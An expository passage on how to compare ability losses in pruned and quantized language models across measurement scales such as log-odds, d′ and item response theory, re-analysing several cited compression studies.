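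This complication gives little reason to doubt the researchers' claim that pruning affects the two abilities differently. If the score rises because pruning has weakened memory more than reading, the effects still differ. Scores that move in opposite directions also cannot be an artefact of the scoring scale, as noted earlier.

The tasks that come with helpful passages show the same pattern, and guessing contributes little to their scores. Jin and colleagues repeated three tasks with other models and pruning methods. One method, LLM-Pruner, removes whole groups of connected weights, and its limits refer only to the layers it was allowed to prune.

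| Pruning method and models | TriviaQA, no passage | TriviaQA, with passage | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, four OPT and LLaMA models | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| SparseGPT, two Pythia models | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Wanda, four OPT and LLaMA models | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| LLM-Pruner, two LLaMA models | 0% | 5% | 20% |

The order never changes, but the gap between the first two columns is only 5 to 20 points of sparsity. In the first three rows, sparsity rose in steps of 10 points, so limits of 30% and 40% could come from two curves that cross the 5% line at almost the same sparsity. The version with passages had only 881 questions, so at a score of 50% the standard error for one model is 1.7 points, while a relative fall of 5% is only 2.5 points. Recall without a passage probably does decline first, but the classification tasks account for much of the contrast between 30% and 60–70%.

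### Later tests of the claim

Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, reached a similar conclusion with models trained to reason at length. They counted a model as having collapsed on a benchmark when it lost more than half its score. The results come from single runs of a 70-billion-weight Llama model pruned with SparseGPT. In this study, MuSiQue tests recall of several linked facts from memory, AIME tests competition mathematics, FOLIO tests logic, and Temporal Sequences tests the ability to work out when someone could have done something.

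| Sparsity | MuSiQue | AIME | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| 30% | 14.0 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |

The choice of cut-off changes the ranking. If a model may lose up to half its score, the highest acceptable sparsities in the table are 30% for MuSiQue, 40% for AIME, 60% for Temporal Sequences and 70% for FOLIO. If it may lose only 5%, they are 30% for MuSiQue, AIME and FOLIO, and 60% for Temporal Sequences. FOLIO is therefore the sturdiest of the four under the first cut-off and tied for the most fragile under the second. Guessing also raises FOLIO scores, since each question has three possible answers. At 70% sparsity, the model kept 63% of its raw FOLIO score but lost 64% of its score above chance.

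Zhang and colleagues infer that pruning damages knowledge more than reasoning, because MuSiQue scores collapsed before AIME scores. Guessing rarely gives a correct answer on either benchmark, so this is better evidence than the classification tasks provide. But a MuSiQue answer requires several facts. If it takes three, each recalled independently, a fall in the score from 13% to 6% means that recall of a single fact fell from 51% to 39%, a loss of less than a quarter. Which score falls more also depends on the sparsity chosen. At 50% sparsity, averaged over three runs, the model kept 50% of its MuSiQue score and only 36% of its AIME score.

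In other tests the opposite seems to happen, and knowledge holds up while reasoning fails. von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, pruned half the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B with Wanda and found that it kept 83.66% of its score on knowledge benchmarks but 40.15% on reasoning benchmarks. The knowledge tests were multiple-choice, and the percentages include points from guessing. On MMLU the model fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, keeping 66% of its raw score but 43% of its above-chance score. On GSM8K it kept 25% of its score. When Wanda removed exactly two weights in every group of four, MMLU fell to 27.6% and GSM8K to 4.4%. That left 7% of the above-chance MMLU score and 6% of the GSM8K score, so knowledge no longer seemed to hold up on MMLU.

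Guessing also inflates the reasoning average. The average includes GPQA-Diamond, a four-option science test on which the model's score fell from 33.3% to 23.3% when half its weights were removed. The lower score is slightly below chance but counts as 70% retained. The GSM8K figure of 25% retained does not account for the number of steps in each problem. If a typical problem takes four independent steps, reliability per step fell from 94% to 66%, which is 71% retained.

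The finding of von Rad and colleagues does not directly contradict that of Jin and colleagues, since reasoning through a mathematics problem is different from reading an answer in a passage. *Sirius* (2024) tested both kinds of task with contextual sparsity, which switches off different parts of the network for each input instead of removing weights permanently. Performance held up well on summarising news articles and answering questions about a given text, but mathematics and programming failed at the same sparsity. Guessing earns few points on any of these tasks, so the result gives some support to the view that the ability to read from the prompt withstands damage well. But the tasks are scored differently. A summary with a few wrong words keeps most of its marks under the usual word-overlap scores, whereas one wrong step can reduce the score for a mathematics answer or a program to zero.

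## Choosing a scale on which to compare two declines

Suppose quantization lowers a model's score from 90% to 80% on a four-option test and from 50% to 38% on a free-answer test. There are at least seven reasonable ways to measure these two falls, and which fall is larger depends on the measure. In the table, P₀ is the intact model's score, P₁ is the degraded model's score, and c is the chance level, which is 0.25 for the four-option test and 0 for the free-answer test.

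| Scale | Formula | Four-option | Free-answer | Larger decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | P₀ − P₁ | 10 | 12 | Free-answer |
| Relative decline | (P₀ − P₁)/P₀ | 11% | 24% | Free-answer |
| Above-chance decline | (P₀ − P₁)/(P₀ − c) | 15% | 24% | Free-answer |
| Growth in errors | (P₀ − P₁)/(1 − P₀) | 100% | 24% | Four-option |
| Chance-corrected log-odds | L(P₀) − L(P₁), where L(P) = ln((P − c)/(1 − P)) | 0.86 | 0.49 | Four-option |
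| Signal-detection index d′ | d′(P₀) − d′(P₁) | 0.55 | about 0.33 | Four-option |
| Item response ability | fall in log-odds ÷ steepness a | 0.86/a | 0.49/a | Depends on each test's a |

The first four scales start from the same fall in points and differ only in what they divide it by. The fall in log-odds combines two of them. It equals −ln(share of the above-chance score kept) + ln(degraded errors/intact errors), which is 0.17 + 0.69 for the four-option test and 0.27 + 0.22 for the free-answer test. The model kept more of its above-chance score on the four-option test, but its errors there doubled from the intact level, so the fall in log-odds is larger on that test.

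### Points lost on the task itself

Comparing declines in percentage points requires no theory of ability. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests a day for each of the two tasks and can afford to run only one of the tasks on the intact model. If the benchmarks resemble the requests, the quantized model gives 1,000 fewer right answers a day on the four-option task and 1,200 fewer on the free-answer task. The company should therefore keep the intact model for the free-answer task, regardless of how the two declines compare in log-odds.

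VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, make the same argument for medicine. In one example, asbestos raises the risk of lung cancer from 0.11% to 0.67% in non-smokers and from 0.95% to 4.50% in smokers. It multiplies the risk by 6.1 for non-smokers and 4.7 for smokers, but adds 0.56 percentage points for non-smokers and 3.55 for smokers. Removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would therefore save more lives, although comparing the ratios would favor starting with non-smokers. They also point out that when two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. Finding an interaction on some scale is therefore unremarkable, and they advise evaluating both scales.

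A deployer can measure small losses in points. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compared models question by question and could attribute declines as small as 0.3% to real damage. Only questions on which the intact and optimized models disagree help detect a decline, so the paper recommends dropping questions that are unlikely to change from right to wrong or vice versa.

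Their recommendation also exposes a weakness of percentage points as a measure of ability. If two versions of a model disagree on 10% of the questions and their scores differ by 1 point, deleting all the questions on which they agree raises the difference to 10 points, though neither model has changed. If a benchmark has many questions that damage never affects, its score will fall by only a few points, and the ability it tests will look resistant to damage.

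### Dividing by the score or by the errors

Relative decline suits readers who care what share of successful results remains. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) recommends it for comparing tasks with different baselines. It works for comparing abilities only if guessing earns nothing and equal damage removes an equal share of the right answers. On the four-option test, a model reduced to guessing would fall from 90% to 25%, a relative decline of only 72%, whereas the decline on the free-answer test could reach 100%.

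The above-chance decline removes this difference, so it is useful for comparing question formats. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a study of quantized models, corrects for chance because some of its questions have two options and others have three. The above-chance decline still depends on the assumed chance level and on the assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random.

A model's strong preference for one answer can distort the result. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed words from the questions instead of weights from the model, and calculated the share of above-chance performance that remained. On MNLI, a three-option test of whether one sentence follows from another, removing all the nouns led DeepSeek-V4-Pro to give the same answer to 87% of the questions, up from 52%. By raw accuracy, the model kept 22% of its above-chance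 performance. They then subtracted each option's average score across all questions from its score on each question, and picked the option with the highest result. This removes a constant preference without using the answer key, and it raised the share kept to 49%. Anyone who has a pruned model's scores for each option can make the same adjustment.

Growth in errors is a useful scale for someone who has to deal with the errors. If one employee can check 100 wrong answers a day, the four-option task in the example needs 20 checkers instead of 10, and the free-answer task needs 62 instead of 50. The four-option task needs fewer extra checkers, but its team has to double.

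This scale needs no correction for guessing. On a four-option test, a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer gets three quarters of those questions wrong, both before and after damage, so the factor cancels. But a model that already gets half its answers wrong can at most double its errors, so losing every right answer on the free-answer test would count as no worse than falling from 90% to 80% on the four-option test. Growth in errors therefore makes abilities with high intact scores look fragile, and it's a poor basis for a general claim about which ability is more easily damaged.

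### Where log-odds break down

If the curve relating ability to score is logistic, with limits at the chance score *c* and 1, chance-corrected log-odds fall by the slope *a* times the loss of ability, as plain log-odds do on a free-answer test. Log-odds also fit well into statistical models of individual right and wrong answers. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) used such a statistical model to analyse 29,923 results from 54 models on nine benchmarks.

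Errors in the answer key break the link, because they put the upper limit below 1. In the example, suppose a perfect model would score only 92% on the four-option test. Replacing 1 − P with 0.92 − P raises the fall in log-odds from 0.86 to 1.96. The same correction would raise the fall on the free-answer test only from 0.49 to 0.53, because its scores are far from the limit.

Errors in the answer key can also change which test shows the larger fall. If the four-option score had fallen from 88% to 84%, the fall in log-odds would be 0.35 with a perfect key, which is smaller than on the free-answer test. If errors limited the score to 92%, the fall would be 0.76, which is larger. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the exact limit, which researchers rarely know to within a few points.

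A score of 100% causes a different problem because its log-odds are infinite. A common remedy is to add half an answer to both the right and the wrong counts. A fall from 100% to 98% on a free-answer test then becomes a log-odds decline of 1.63 with 100 questions and 3.73 with 1,000, so the apparent damage depends mostly on the length of the test. A score of 0 causes the same problem on a free-answer test, and on a four-option test any score at or below 25% has no chance-corrected log-odds.

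Just above chance, chance-corrected log-odds are defined but extremely sensitive to small changes in score. A drop from 27% to 26% on a four-option test lowers them by 0.71, nearly as much as a drop from 90% to 80%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 27% is 1.4 percentage points. If either score is within a few standard errors of chance or 100%, it's better to report that the test can't measure the decline on this scale than to choose a correction just to get a number.

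### The index d′ for several options

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, describes a choice among options differently. Each option produces some strength of evidence, and the chooser takes the strongest. For a test with M options, suppose that the strength of each wrong option follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the right option's strength follows the same distribution shifted up by d′. The probability of a right answer is

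P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(M−1) dx

where φ is the normal density and Φ is the share of the normal distribution below a given value. The integral adds up, over every possible strength x of the right option, the probability that all M − 1 wrong options are weaker.

There is no simple formula for turning P into d′, but Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, found a good approximation:

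d′ ≈ m + σ × z(P)

Here z(P) is the point on the normal distribution below which a share P lies, and m and σ depend only on the number of options. For four options, m is 0.839 and σ is 1.255. A score of 90% has z = 1.282, which gives a d′ of 2.45, and a score of 80% has z = 0.842, which gives 1.89. The fall, calculated from the unrounded values, is 0.55. The approximation is usually within 0.01 of the exact value, except near chance and above 95%. R Documentation's *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice* describes a function that calculates d′.

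d′ is mainly useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options. A score of 60% corresponds to a d′ of 1.16 with four options and 1.65 with eight, because the model has to pick the right answer from among more wrong ones.

A free-answer test has no fixed number of options, so applying d′ to one requires assuming a number. The choice hardly affects the size of a fall. Going from 50% to 38% lowers d′ by 0.33 with 100 assumed options and by 0.32 with 1,000. The choice affects the level of d′ much more, since the intact score of 50% gives 2.50 with 100 options and 3.24 with 1,000. The theory also assumes that the wrong options are equally tempting and independent of each other, and that the model is not biased towards a letter or position. But test writers usually try to make some wrong answers more tempting than others, and damaged models are often biased towards a letter.

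The guessing correction and d′ predict different scores when wrong options are added to a test. Suppose a model scores 60% with four options. If it either knows the answer or guesses, as the guessing correction assumes, it knows 46.7% of the answers and should score 53% with eight options. If it compares strengths of evidence, as d′ assumes, it should score 44%. Adding wrong options of similar quality would therefore help to show which scale suits the intact model, and repeating the test on the degraded model would show whether the same scale suits it.

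### Ability estimated from individual questions

The scales so far use only the total score. Item response theory can also use which questions a model answered correctly. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) first estimates each question's difficulty and steepness from the answers of many models. It then holds these values fixed and finds the ability that makes a new model's right and wrong answers most probable. Two models with the same accuracy can receive different abilities because steeper questions carry more weight.

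These estimates have a clearer link to ability than total scores do, but they need answers from a large panel of models. They also don't solve how to compare two abilities. In the example, the four-option test shows the larger loss of ability if the two tests' curves are equally steep, but the free-answer test does if the four-option curve is more than about 1.8 times as steep as the free-answer curve.

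Steepness can vary much more than that. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, used records of 6,544 models to fit separate curves for the 57 subjects of MMLU. Within each subject, they set the standard deviation of ability in a large reference group of models to one, and they caution that the scales are not directly comparable across subjects. The average steepness ranged from 0.158 for high school mathematics to 1.933 for high school government and politics. If every question had its subject's average steepness, a fall of 0.5 in log-odds would be 0.15 standard deviations of ability in government and 1.9 in mathematics.

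Some of that range may be a floor effect. The formula makes no allowance for guessing, so a hard four-option question on which most models guess will look flat, and the mathematics questions were among the hardest for these models. Ability estimates also depend on how answers are recorded. For the 22 models with both kinds of record, right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher abilities than the probabilities assigned to the right options. Comparing an intact model with a degraded one therefore requires the same kind of record for both.

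Holding the question values fixed also assumes that damage makes the model less able without changing which questions are hard. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested a similar assumption for translation. They fitted curves to the answers of just over 100 models on translated benchmarks, aligned each language with English using the most stable questions, and checked whether the other questions had become unusually hard or easy. They traced the changes in difficulty to particular questions that shifted in translation, not to an effect across a whole language.

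Steepness was less stable across languages than difficulty. For the questions of MGSM, a translated set of grade-school mathematics problems, agreement between languages was 0.52 to 0.54 for difficulty but only 0.18 to 0.19 for steepness, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Quantization may change the difficulty and steepness of questions less than translation does, but this would need checking. Researchers could run the same test on a panel of intact models and their quantized versions, comparing levels of precision instead of languages. If many questions shift, a single loss of ability is a poor description of the damage.

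### A correction that changed the ranking

Dividing one measure by another can create an apparent effect of compression. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) studied whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at about 5 bits. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

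Cacioli used two measures of this separation. The first, AUROC₂, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The second is meta-d′ divided by the model's actual d′ on the task. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed link between confidence and correctness, and dividing it by the actual d′ is meant to correct for the task's difficulty. The table gives each value at 16 bits and then at 5 bits.

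| Subject area | d′ | meta-d′ | meta-d′/d′ | AUROC₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.559 to 0.891 | 0.862 to 0.540 | 1.54 to 0.61 | 0.680 to 0.710 |
| History | 0.722 to 0.675 | 0.339 to 0.415 | 0.47 to 0.62 | 0.672 to 0.669 |
| Geography | 0.648 to 0.410 | 0.518 to 0.497 | 0.80 to 1.21 | 0.668 to 0.629 |
| Science | 0.461 to 0.365 | 0.663 to 0.493 | 1.44 to 1.35 | 0.643 to 0.619 |

Arts went from the best subject area to the worst on the divided measure. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two formats on this measure, although the printed ranks give −0.20. The four areas kept the same order in both formats on AUROC₂, a correlation of 1.00. Someone who saw only the divided measure would conclude that quantization had changed the order of the subject areas in the model's self-knowledge.

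Dividing meta-d′ by d′ seems to have caused most of the change in ranking. The rank correlation for meta-d′ alone is 0.80. In arts, meta-d′ was 37% lower at 5 bits and d′ was 59% higher, so the ratio fell by 61%.

With only four subject areas and one model, neither correlation is precise. Two random orders of four items match exactly one time in 24, and the AUROC₂ values at 16 bits were all within 0.04 of each other. The ratio is also known to be unstable when d′ is low, and d′ for science was below 0.5 in both formats. At 16 bits, d′ was lower for science than for arts even though the model answered more science questions correctly (69.6% against 64.7%), so d′ does not simply track accuracy. Noise in d′, the ratio's denominator, may largely explain the reordering, which would be another reason not to attribute it to quantization.

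The above-chance decline is safer in one respect, because it divides by the intact model's score, which damage can't change. But a ratio of two scores from the same degraded model, such as its tool-use score divided by its general accuracy, has the same weakness as Cacioli's divided measure, because damage can change the denominator.

### False interactions from a single index

An index that doesn't match how the answers arise can also create an interaction. Rhodes, Cowan and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction effects on common measures of sensitivity*, studied this in memory tests where people say whether they have seen an item before. Such tests give a hit rate h, the share of old items called old, and a false-alarm rate f, the share of new items called old. A yes/no benchmark gives the same two rates if "yes" replaces "old".

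One common index of recognition memory, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (h − f), assumes that people either recognise an item or guess. Another, d′ = z(h) − z(f), assumes that memory strength varies continuously. Accuracy on a balanced test is (h − f)/2 + 1/2, so anyone who compares falls in accuracy is making the first assumption, probably without meaning to.

Suppose two models take a balanced yes/no benchmark, and each is equally accurate on the "yes" and "no" questions. Pruning lowers the strong model's accuracy from 95% to 90% and the weak model's from 75% to 70%. Both models' h − f falls by 0.10, but d′ falls by 0.73 for the strong model and 0.30 for the weak one. Neither model favours an answer, so this discrepancy comes entirely from the scales.

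Rhodes and colleagues simulated two groups of people in two conditions, with 1,000 data sets per setting and no true interaction. When both group and condition had large effects, the wrong index often produced a significant interaction, and did so more often with more data. With all-or-none memory and 48 people per group, the false-alarm rate of the test for d′ rose above 80%, where 5% is normal. With continuous memory and 24 people per group, the rate for h − f reached about 70%.

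Even d′, the right index when memory is continuous, began to produce false interactions near the ceiling, when the best group's expected rates were 98% hits and 2% false alarms. The cause, that each index stretches a different part of the range, also applies when comparing two models. The rates of false interactions don't carry over, because they depend on the simulated differences between people.

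### When several scales agree

Rhodes and colleagues advise researchers to find out which process suits the task before choosing an index. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates why that is hard to do with only a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. In its example, Tim and John each see 1,000 old and 1,000 new objects. Tim calls 900 of the old objects and 500 of the new ones "old", while John calls 800 of the old objects and 150 of the new ones "old". All the common indices, including accuracy, h − f and d′, rank John's memory higher. But Tim is just more willing to say "old". If he demanded as much evidence as John, he would have 850 hits and 100 false alarms, better than John on both counts.

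Scales that share a mistaken assumption can therefore agree and still be wrong. Brady and colleagues recommend asking people to choose between an old and a new object, so that the result doesn't depend on how readily they say "old". With a language model, researchers can also record the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and vary the cut-off to compare the intact and degraded models at the same false-alarm rate.

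The claim determines which scales are defensible. For the opening pair of tests, someone deploying the model can use percentage points and conclude that the free-answer task loses more. For a claim about abilities, relative decline and growth in errors are both hard to defend, the first because the tests have different chance levels and the second because the intact model scores differently on them. The above-chance decline is larger on the free-answer test, but the falls in log-odds and d′ are larger on the four-option test, so these scores don't establish which ability was damaged more.

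If the free-answer score had fallen from 70% to 20% instead, its decline would be larger than the four-option test's on each of the first six scales in the table. For example, the above-chance score would fall by 71% on the free-answer test and 15% on the four-option test, and the log-odds would fall by 2.23 and 0.86. The estimated loss of ability would still be larger on the four-option test if the free-answer curve were more than 2.6 times as steep as the four-option curve, so a researcher would also need some evidence about steepness. Researchers should report the raw scores and the results on several scales, and call a difference robust only if it has the same direction on every scale that is defensible for the claim.

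## Checking the claim that pruned models recognise answers they cannot produce

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report that compressed models can still pick the right answer from a list but can no longer write it. If so, anyone who tests a pruned chatbot only on multiple-choice questions will overrate it. Some also conclude that pruning leaves the knowledge in place and mainly makes it harder to express. But floor and ceiling effects could also produce a gap between the two formats, because multiple choice has a higher chance level and the intact model usually scores higher on it.

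### The same MMLU questions in two formats

Song and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then tested each shortened model on the same MMLU questions in two formats, by comparing likelihoods and by letting the model write until it reached an answer. With likelihoods, only removing the first few layers lowered accuracy much. When the model had to write, removing middle and later layers also lowered accuracy substantially. They concluded that likelihood scoring makes compressed models look much less fragile than they are.

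A single weakened ability could explain this difference, but the subject matter can't, because the questions were the same. Removing an early layer damages the model enough to lower both scores, while removing a later layer may do milder damage that lowers the score only in the more demanding format. Two layers, one of which matters more for the likelihood score and the other more for the written score, would be evidence against this explanation. Song and colleagues published the MMLU results as curves and don't identify such a pair. Formatting failures may also have lowered the written scores. The pattern may not be general, since Gromov and colleagues found that Llama-2-70B's MMLU score stayed level even when the model wrote out its reasoning.

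The test format can also change conclusions about mathematical ability. Removing a layer from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its standard accuracy by at most 0.06 on MathQA, a set of word problems where it chose among given answers. On GSM8K, where it had to write out solutions, the worst removals lowered its score by about 0.6. MathQA has five options, so guessing scores about 20%, and a model that starts not far above that has little room to fall. Someone who ran only MathQA could therefore mistakenly conclude that mathematical ability is robust to layer removal.

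### Mathematics, code and summaries

Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then tested the models on GSM8K, HumanEval+ (short programs that must pass a set of tests) and XSUM (summaries of news articles). Removing certain layers sharply lowered the mathematics and programming scores, but the summaries barely got worse unless the model could no longer write coherent text. All three tasks require writing, so the need to write can't explain the difference.

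The errors were often elementary. One pruned model multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. Another opened a square bracket in a program and closed it with a round one, a type of error that became much more common after layer 23 was removed from Qwen. Repetitive or garbled text did not explain the failures. Near the sharpest drops in Qwen and Llama, the text stayed largely fluent. Mistral without layer 24 produced rambling text after giving valid answers, but its task scores did not drop.

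Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic separately from writing by giving the model 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and comparing the probabilities it gave the ten digits as the first token of its answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama clearly lowered accuracy. Average accuracy across models fell to 29% when a quarter of the layers were removed.

They present this test as evidence that pruning damages arithmetic itself, and it is good evidence for that. It is also evidence against the claim that pruned models recognise answers they cannot produce. Choosing among ten digits is in effect a multiple-choice test with a chance level of about 10%, and the pruned models did badly on it. They probably could no longer recognise at least some of the GSM8K answers they had stopped producing.

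Retraining helped only partly, even under favourable conditions. Shrestha and colleagues had each intact model write eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem, then trained all the pruned model's weights on those solutions. Llama rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model, and Qwen rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. The 11.3% is unlikely to be a firm limit, because a version of Mistral with seven layers removed instead of eight reached 28.5% after reinforcement learning.

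The paper's headline result is that pruned Llama kept 90% of its multiple-choice score and 63% of its score on written tasks, but the multiple-choice figure includes points from guessing. Subtracting the chance score (1/k for k answer options) from each of the seven multiple-choice scores lowers the 90% to 76%. Much of that change comes from OpenBookQA, and using its measured floor of about 15% instead of 25% gives an average of 82%. The gap between multiple-choice and written tasks therefore shrinks from 27 points to between 12 and 19.

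On a single pair of benchmarks, the result depends on the model. The table shows how much performance each model kept after some of its layers were removed by the same rule and it was retrained on answers its own intact version gave to general instructions.

| Model | MMLU, raw | MMLU, above chance | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 31% | 33% |

Subtracting chance removes the gap between choosing and writing answers for Qwen, but not for Llama. Scores on the written tasks also don't fall together. Qwen kept 86% of its XSUM score and 33% of its GSM8K score, while Mistral kept 7% and 40%. Mistral may have scored low on XSUM because it wrote adequate summaries and then failed to stop, as it did when layer 24 was removed.

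von Rad and colleagues tested a model with a wider gap. Minitron-Depth is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that lost half its layers and then received about 94 billion tokens of further training. It scored 60.9% on MMLU, almost the same as the intact model's 61.4%, but only 30.0% on GSM8K, against 76.8%. Neither MMLU score is near a floor or ceiling. However, the intact model had been trained to follow instructions, and the released Minitron had not. When Shrestha and colleagues tested Minitron, they reported a GSM8K score of 23.9% as 49% retained, which implies an intact score of about 49% instead of 77%. Against that baseline, Minitron's 30.0% would be 62% retained.

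Quantization can produce a similar contrast. With AWQ, a method that stores weights at 4 bits, the instruction-trained Llama fell only from 61.4% to 61.2% on MMLU but from 30.2% to 22.0% on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. Both tests used the same instruction-trained model, so this comparison has no mismatch in training, but one test measures exam knowledge and the other mathematics.

### From logits to probabilities

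He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, offer an explanation for the gap. A layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. The researchers removed either eight attention parts or eight MLP parts from Mistral-7B-Instruct, without retraining it.

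| Test | Intact | Eight attention parts removed | Eight MLP parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1% | 62.0% | 59.1% |
| BoolQ | 85.9% | 86.0% | 78.2% |
| GSM8K | 48.4% | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| NQ-Open (short factual answers) | 27.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Correcting for chance leaves this gap almost unchanged. Without the attention parts, the model lost a quarter of its NQ-Open score and almost none of its MMLU score. Long chains of steps can't explain the gap, because NQ-Open answers are only a few words long. But the MMLU score can stay level while the margins between right and wrong options shrink, and the two benchmarks also test different facts.

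The explanation concerns the last step before the model picks a token. The final layer's output gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. He and colleagues found that pruning hardly changed the direction of the vector of logits but changed the vector of probabilities a great deal. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. For small changes they derived

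1 − similarity of the probabilities ≈ Var(Δz)/(2T²)

where Δz is the change in each logit, the variance gives more weight to probable tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probabilities are spread.

For example, suppose two tokens have logits of 10 and 9.5, and pruning changes them to 9.5 and 10. The logits before and after pruning have a similarity of 0.999. The probabilities change from 62% and 38% to 38% and 62%, so their similarity is only 0.89.

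This describes the numbers correctly, but it doesn't explain why one format fails and the other doesn't. Softmax never changes the order of the tokens, so greedy decoding picks the same token from the logits as from the probabilities. A multiple-choice test that compares letters also picks the highest value. In the example, the error occurred before softmax, when the two logits swapped places, and this swap barely changed the cosine similarity.

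An option letter competes with three others, while a written token competes with the rest of the vocabulary. Writing an answer also requires the model to get more choices right. He and colleagues measured this second effect on Qwen2.5-7B, using a few simple prompts such as a word problem about selling clips. The pruned model's output was close to the intact model's at the first token but diverged at later ones, partly because each model was by then continuing a different text. Having more competing tokens and more choices to get right makes writing a harder test, even if producing answers is not a separate ability.

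### The paired test on Qwen3-8B

*The Benchmark Illusion* (June 2026) offers the most direct evidence, because it tests the same questions in written-answer and multiple-choice formats, before and after pruning. The main experiment used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B. The questions came from TyDiQA, a multilingual reading test, with 200 in each of nine languages. In the written version, the model saw a passage and a question and wrote a short answer. The multiple-choice version compared the likelihoods the model assigned to the right answer and three wrong ones.

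The experiment tests reading, not the recall of stored facts, which limits what the results can show. The passage stays in the prompt and TyDiQA's answers are phrases from it, so pruning can't have erased them.

The other detail is that a written answer counts as right if it contains the reference answer word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The paper illustrates the failure with a question about when the Azores were discovered. The intact model wrote "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which was marked wrong, although it is consistent with 1427 and only less precise.

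The researchers divide each fall in accuracy by the accuracy that could be lost, and report average declines of 0.21 for written answers and 0.05 for multiple choice. They conclude that different baselines don't explain the gap. The division corrects for guessing but not for the ceiling effect, and the intact model scored 90% on multiple choice.

### Recalculating the two declines

The paper doesn't give log-odds or d′, but we can calculate both from its average scores. The last column uses a version of the test whose wrong options were the ones spelled most like the right answer.

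| Measure | Written answers | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, similar options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 46.9% to 37.8% | 90.0% to 86.8% | 85.0% to 82.1% |
| Percentage points | 9.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Above-chance decline | 19% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance-corrected log-odds | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| d′ | about 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Written answers decline more than multiple choice on every scale, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the scale. The above-chance decline is four times as large for written answers. In log-odds, written answers fall by 0.37 and multiple choice by 0.33, or by 0.23 with the similar options. If we treat all the scores as separate samples, each of these falls has a standard error of about 0.1, so we can't distinguish 0.37 from 0.33, or even from 0.23, using these averages. A paired analysis would be more precise, but it needs the counts of questions that changed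 from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

The written and multiple-choice averages do not quite cover the same questions. The written averages come from 100 questions per language (the paper counts 560 failures by the pruned model, which is 62.2% of 900), while the multiple-choice averages appear to come from all 200.

Another of the paper's results suggests that this matters. In a test of different calibration texts (the sample text that Wanda uses to decide which weights to remove), the pruned model scored 43.8 points higher on multiple choice than on written answers. If its multiple-choice score was again 86.8%, it wrote 43.0% of the answers correctly. With the reported decline of 0.21, the intact model would have written about 54% correctly, and the fall in log-odds would be 0.46 instead of 0.37. The gap would then be larger than in the table, but still much less than fourfold.

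The chance level is uncertain too. In the standard version, the wrong options were correct answers to other questions, so a model could often find the right option by checking which one appears in the passage, without reading the question. If this shortcut alone gave a score of 55%, the fall in log-odds on multiple choice would be 0.37, the same as for written answers. But copying a phrase from the passage must also score above zero in the written format. If it scored 10%, the fall in log-odds for written answers would be 0.44. Running both formats with the questions removed would measure both floors.

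### Following individual questions

Average scores can't show whether the same questions failed in both formats, so the researchers also looked at the questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both. For some of these, the pruned model still chose the right option but no longer wrote the answer. The researchers call these questions recognition-only, and they made up 12% of the set in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. The pruned model failed few questions in both formats.

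Lucky guessing can't account for this. A model that was only guessing would get about three quarters of such questions wrong in both formats. Even if the passage raised the chance of a correct guess to 55%, the model would still get nearly half wrong in both.

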